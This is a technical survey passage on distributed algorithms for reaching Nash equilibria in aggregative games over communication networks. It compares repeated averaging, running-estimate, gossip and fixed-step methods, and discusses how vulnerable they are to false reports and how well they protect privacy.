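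The limit is an ε-Nash equilibrium in the generalised sense, in which players consider only deviations that respect the shared constraint. This time the bound has no 1/N term, because each player's gradient includes the player's own effect on its estimate. Enough rounds can therefore make ε as small as desired for a fixed population. If the other constants in the bound don't grow with N, the number of rounds needed grows like log(√N/ε). The proof assumes that the marginal costs of the average game are strongly monotone. Costs needn't be quadratic or weights symmetric, but every link must carry messages both ways because prices travel in the opposite direction to actions.

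In the paper's test, five firms sell one product in 43 markets connected by 51 roads, and each market can take only a limited amount. The firms communicate on a ring. As ν rose from 2 to 20, the equilibria approached the equilibrium of the average game, and the maximum gain to any firm from deviating shrank.

The theoretical conditions were much stricter than necessary here. The algorithm converged with a step size of 0.05, more than 100,000 times the theoretical maximum of 0.0000004. The general formula required at least 67 rounds to make marginal costs strongly monotone in the approximate game, but a numerical check showed that 11 were enough.

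### Keeping a running estimate

Repeated averaging starts from scratch after every response, although the average has usually changed little. The second method keeps the old estimate and updates it. Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag (2016), in *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs*, give each player i an estimate v_i of the population average, which starts at the player's own action. One iteration has three steps:

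1. Player i replaces its estimate with the weighted average of its neighbours' estimates and its own.
2. It uses this new estimate to choose its next action.
3. It adds the change in its own action to its estimate.

Without the third step, the estimates would settle on the average of the starting actions and miss everything that happened later.

The third step keeps the mean of the estimates equal to the true average, even when every estimate is wrong. The two are equal at the start because each player's initial estimate is their own action. Averaging with doubly stochastic weights leaves the sum of the estimates unchanged, since the weights given to each old estimate add up to 1. The third step then adds each player's change in action to their estimate, so the sum of the estimates changes by the same amount as the sum of the actions.

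For example, on the three-person line with the repaired weights, everyone starts at 0 and moves to the midpoint between their estimate and their private view.

| Iteration | Actions | Estimates after the correction | Mean of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.500 | 0, 0, 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0, 0.083, 0.667 | 0, 0.250, 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.042, 0.125, 0.708 | 0.125, 0.292, 0.458 | 0.292 |
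| 7 | 0.164, 0.164, 0.664 | 0.340, 0.331, 0.321 | 0.331 |
| Limit | 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333 |

After seven iterations, each with one communication round, all three actions are within 0.003 of the limit. Repeated averaging from the same start takes about as many responses but much more communication. It needs at least 54 rounds, nine before each of six responses, just to bring every action within 0.01 of the limit.

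Running estimates may not converge if players move all the way to their best responses. Suppose five people on a ring give each of their two neighbours a weight of 1/2 and themselves none, and respond in the same way. Some errors then grow by nearly half in every iteration. When a player raises its action by 1, its estimate also rises by 1, but the true average rises by only 1/5. Its neighbours receive this inflated estimate and overreact before further averaging can spread it out. On the same ring, repeated averaging converges for any ν. Running estimates also converge there if players move only a quarter of the way to their best responses, and errors then shrink by at least 7% per iteration.

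### Small steps and gossip

Koshal and colleagues avoid the problem by using gradient steps that shrink over time. In the second step of the rule, player i moves a distance proportional to α_k down the slope of its cost and projects the result onto its constraint set. The step sizes α_k must add up to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum.

The information links run both ways and may change in every round. The network can be disconnected in any round, as long as the links from every Q consecutive rounds together connect everyone. Action sets are convex and compact, and marginal costs are strictly monotone, which is slightly weaker than strong monotonicity. Under these conditions, play converges to the unique Nash equilibrium. Players include their own effect on the total when they compute the slope of their cost, so no error of order 1/N remains.

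The proof first bounds the estimation error. Old errors shrink by a factor β per round, while each new action adds an error proportional to the latest step size. The errors therefore shrink as the steps do. The squared distance to the equilibrium then falls in every round, apart from disturbances whose total is finite. This distance can't settle at a positive value, because the step sizes sum to infinity and would keep reducing it.

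The theorem gives no convergence rate for the actions, and its bound on the estimation error can be very loose. If no weight in use is below w, the proof uses β = (1 − w/(4N²))^(1/Q). For the ring of 100 players with weights of 1/2 and 1/4, old errors could take about 111,000 rounds to halve under this bound, but the matrix's eigenvalues show that they halve within 702 rounds.

In the gossip version, players don't need a common clock. Each wakes at random times and contacts one neighbour. The two average their estimates, then each takes a gradient step and adds the change in its own action to its estimate. Everyone else does nothing. Averaging preserves the sum of the two estimates, so the mean of all estimates still equals the population's average action. Players choose their step sizes based on how often they themselves have updated. On a fixed, connected network with two-way links, play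 converges to the equilibrium with probability 1 if the steps shrink. With constant steps, Koshal and colleagues prove only that the error stays within a bound.

### Faster convergence with fixed steps

Shrinking steps slow progress in later iterations. Zhu, Zhang and You (2021) proved in *Networked Aggregative Games with Linear Convergence* that fixed steps can give linear convergence, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. Players calculate a projected gradient step as before but move only a fraction β of the way to its end point. With β = 1 and shrinking gradient steps, this would be the algorithm of Koshal and colleagues.

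The proof tracks both the squared distance D of the actions from the equilibrium and the squared error E of the estimates. With exact estimates, D would shrink at a rate proportional to β, but estimation errors increase it, also in proportion to β. Averaging shrinks E at a rate that doesn't depend on β, while changes in the actions increase it in proportion to β². If β is small enough, the β² effect is so weak that both errors shrink geometrically. A poorly connected network averages more slowly, so it may need a smaller β.

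This result needs stronger assumptions than the one with shrinking steps. Marginal costs must be strongly monotone and Lipschitz continuous, and the network must be fixed and connected, with two-way links.

Carnevale, Fabiani and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed equilibrium seeking in aggregative games*, reach the same kind of rate by separating time scales. Each player i stores z_i, an estimate of the aggregate minus the player's own contribution. Adding that contribution back gives the running estimate described above, with the same correction. Players again move only a fraction δ of the way to the end of a projected gradient step.

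The analysis treats the estimates as a fast process and the actions as a slow one. If the actions were fixed, averaging would bring every estimate to the true aggregate at a geometric rate. The actions would follow an ordinary gradient method if the estimates were always exact, and this method converges when marginal costs are strongly monotone. For small enough δ, the actions change slowly enough for the estimates to stay close to the true aggregate, and the combined process converges linearly to the Nash equilibrium. The theorem shows that suitable step sizes exist but doesn't give a formula for them.

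Carnevale and colleagues allow one-way links as long as every player can reach every other and the weights are doubly stochastic. They do not require action sets to be bounded. The aggregate need not be an average of actions, since each player may contribute a function of its action, with the function known only to that player.

In their test, which uses this freedom, 321 electric vehicles plan a day's charging on a model of a Portuguese distribution grid with 94 connection points. The aggregate is a list of 2,256 voltages, one for each point in each hour, and a vehicle's effect on it depends on where the vehicle is plugged in. Every message has to carry an estimate of the whole list. The algorithm converged, but the information network was dense. Each possible link existed with probability 0.7, so each vehicle received messages from about 224 others. The test shows that the method can handle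 a realistic aggregate, but not how it performs when vehicles have only a few neighbours.

Liu and Huang (2025) study networks whose links switch over time in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Constrained Aggregative Games*. As in the theorem of Koshal and colleagues, the network may be disconnected at every moment if the links that appear during each period of some fixed length together connect all players. Links may now be one-way, but each player's incoming and outgoing weights must have equal sums at every moment. This balance serves the same purpose as double stochasticity in discrete rounds.

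In Liu and Huang's method, players adjust continuously, moving towards the end point of a projected gradient step while two internal variables track the aggregate. Under strong monotonicity and Lipschitz conditions, actions converge exponentially to the Nash equilibrium. The projection keeps actions within their limits, which an earlier method for such networks could not do. The result is for continuous time, so it doesn't by itself establish how large a step players could take if they communicated in rounds.

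### Communication, exactness and incentives

The table compares the methods. They all need doubly stochastic or balanced weights, and those that use gradient steps also need monotone marginal costs.

| Method | How players move | Information links | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated averaging (Parise and colleagues) | Full response, with memory if needed | Fixed | ε-Nash, even with exact averages |
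| Repeated averaging with a shared limit (Parise and colleagues) | Gradient steps | Fixed, carrying messages both ways | ε-Nash, with ε falling to zero as ν grows |
| Running estimates (Koshal and colleagues) | Shrinking gradient steps | Two-way, connected over time | Exact, no rate |
| Gossip (Koshal and colleagues) | Shrinking gradient steps by two players at a time | Two-way, fixed | Exact with probability 1 |
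| Running estimates (Zhu and colleagues) | Fixed gradient steps | Two-way, fixed | Exact, linear rate |
| Running estimates (Carnevale and colleagues) | Fixed gradient steps | One-way allowed, fixed | Exact, linear rate |
| Running estimates (Liu and Huang) | Continuous gradient adjustment | One-way allowed, connected over time | Exact, exponential rate |

Running estimates use one exchange per iteration, but gradient methods may need many iterations. Repeated averaging uses at least ν exchanges per iteration, but gives players better information each time they act. It suits settings where messages are easy to send and actions are hard to change, such as when a factory has to reschedule production.

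The methods also require different behaviour from a selfish player. In the method of Parise and colleagues, players always respond optimally to their estimates, while a player who takes a small gradient step passes up a better action that it could calculate. Koshal and colleagues accept that best responses are the natural choice for fully rational players, but they defend gradient steps for engineered systems, where a designer picks the rule, and for players who find best responses too demanding to compute.

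Players must pass on honest estimates as well as choose their actions by the rule. Running estimates are particularly vulnerable to false reports, because the property that keeps their mean exact also preserves any false number that enters it. Suppose three firms have no production costs and the price is 1 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each produces 1/4 and earns 0.0625. Now one firm adds 0.1 to its estimate, once, and otherwise follows the averaging rule. All the estimates of total output then settle 0.1 too high. The two honest firms cut their output to 0.2, while the dishonest firm, which knows about the error and subtracts it, produces 0.3. The price rises to 0.3 and the dishonest firm earns 0.09, or 44% more than before.

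A lost message can do the same kind of lasting damage if it changes the sum of the estimates. Repeated averaging is less vulnerable to this because each iteration starts again from actual actions. A firm would have to lie in every iteration to keep its advantage, but the method doesn't prevent this.

Shakarami, De Persis and Monshizadeh (2019), in *Privacy and Robustness Guarantees in Distributed Dynamics for Aggregative Games*, address two reasons why players might not cooperate. The first is privacy. Under Koshal and colleagues' rule, a player's first message is its own action. Under Shakarami and colleagues' rule, players exchange only auxiliary variables, and an eavesdropper who sees every message can't reconstruct their private data. Adding random noise to messages would also protect privacy, but it would change where play settles.

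The second is that some players may be stubborn or not fully rational. Players continuously adjust their actions along the slopes of their costs, and the theorem limits how far bounded disturbances can push play from the equilibrium. The main condition is that each player's own action must affect its marginal cost more strongly than the aggregate does, after weighting by the player's share in the aggregate. Each player can check this condition on its own.

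Their rule also constantly pulls each estimate towards the player's own contribution, while communication evens out the differences. The mean of the estimates therefore returns to the true aggregate after any disturbance, and the effect of the firm's single lie would fade. The drawback is that the mean is no longer exact while actions are changing. A firm that keeps lying can still shift the outcome. The bound limits this shift but does not make honesty more profitable than lying.
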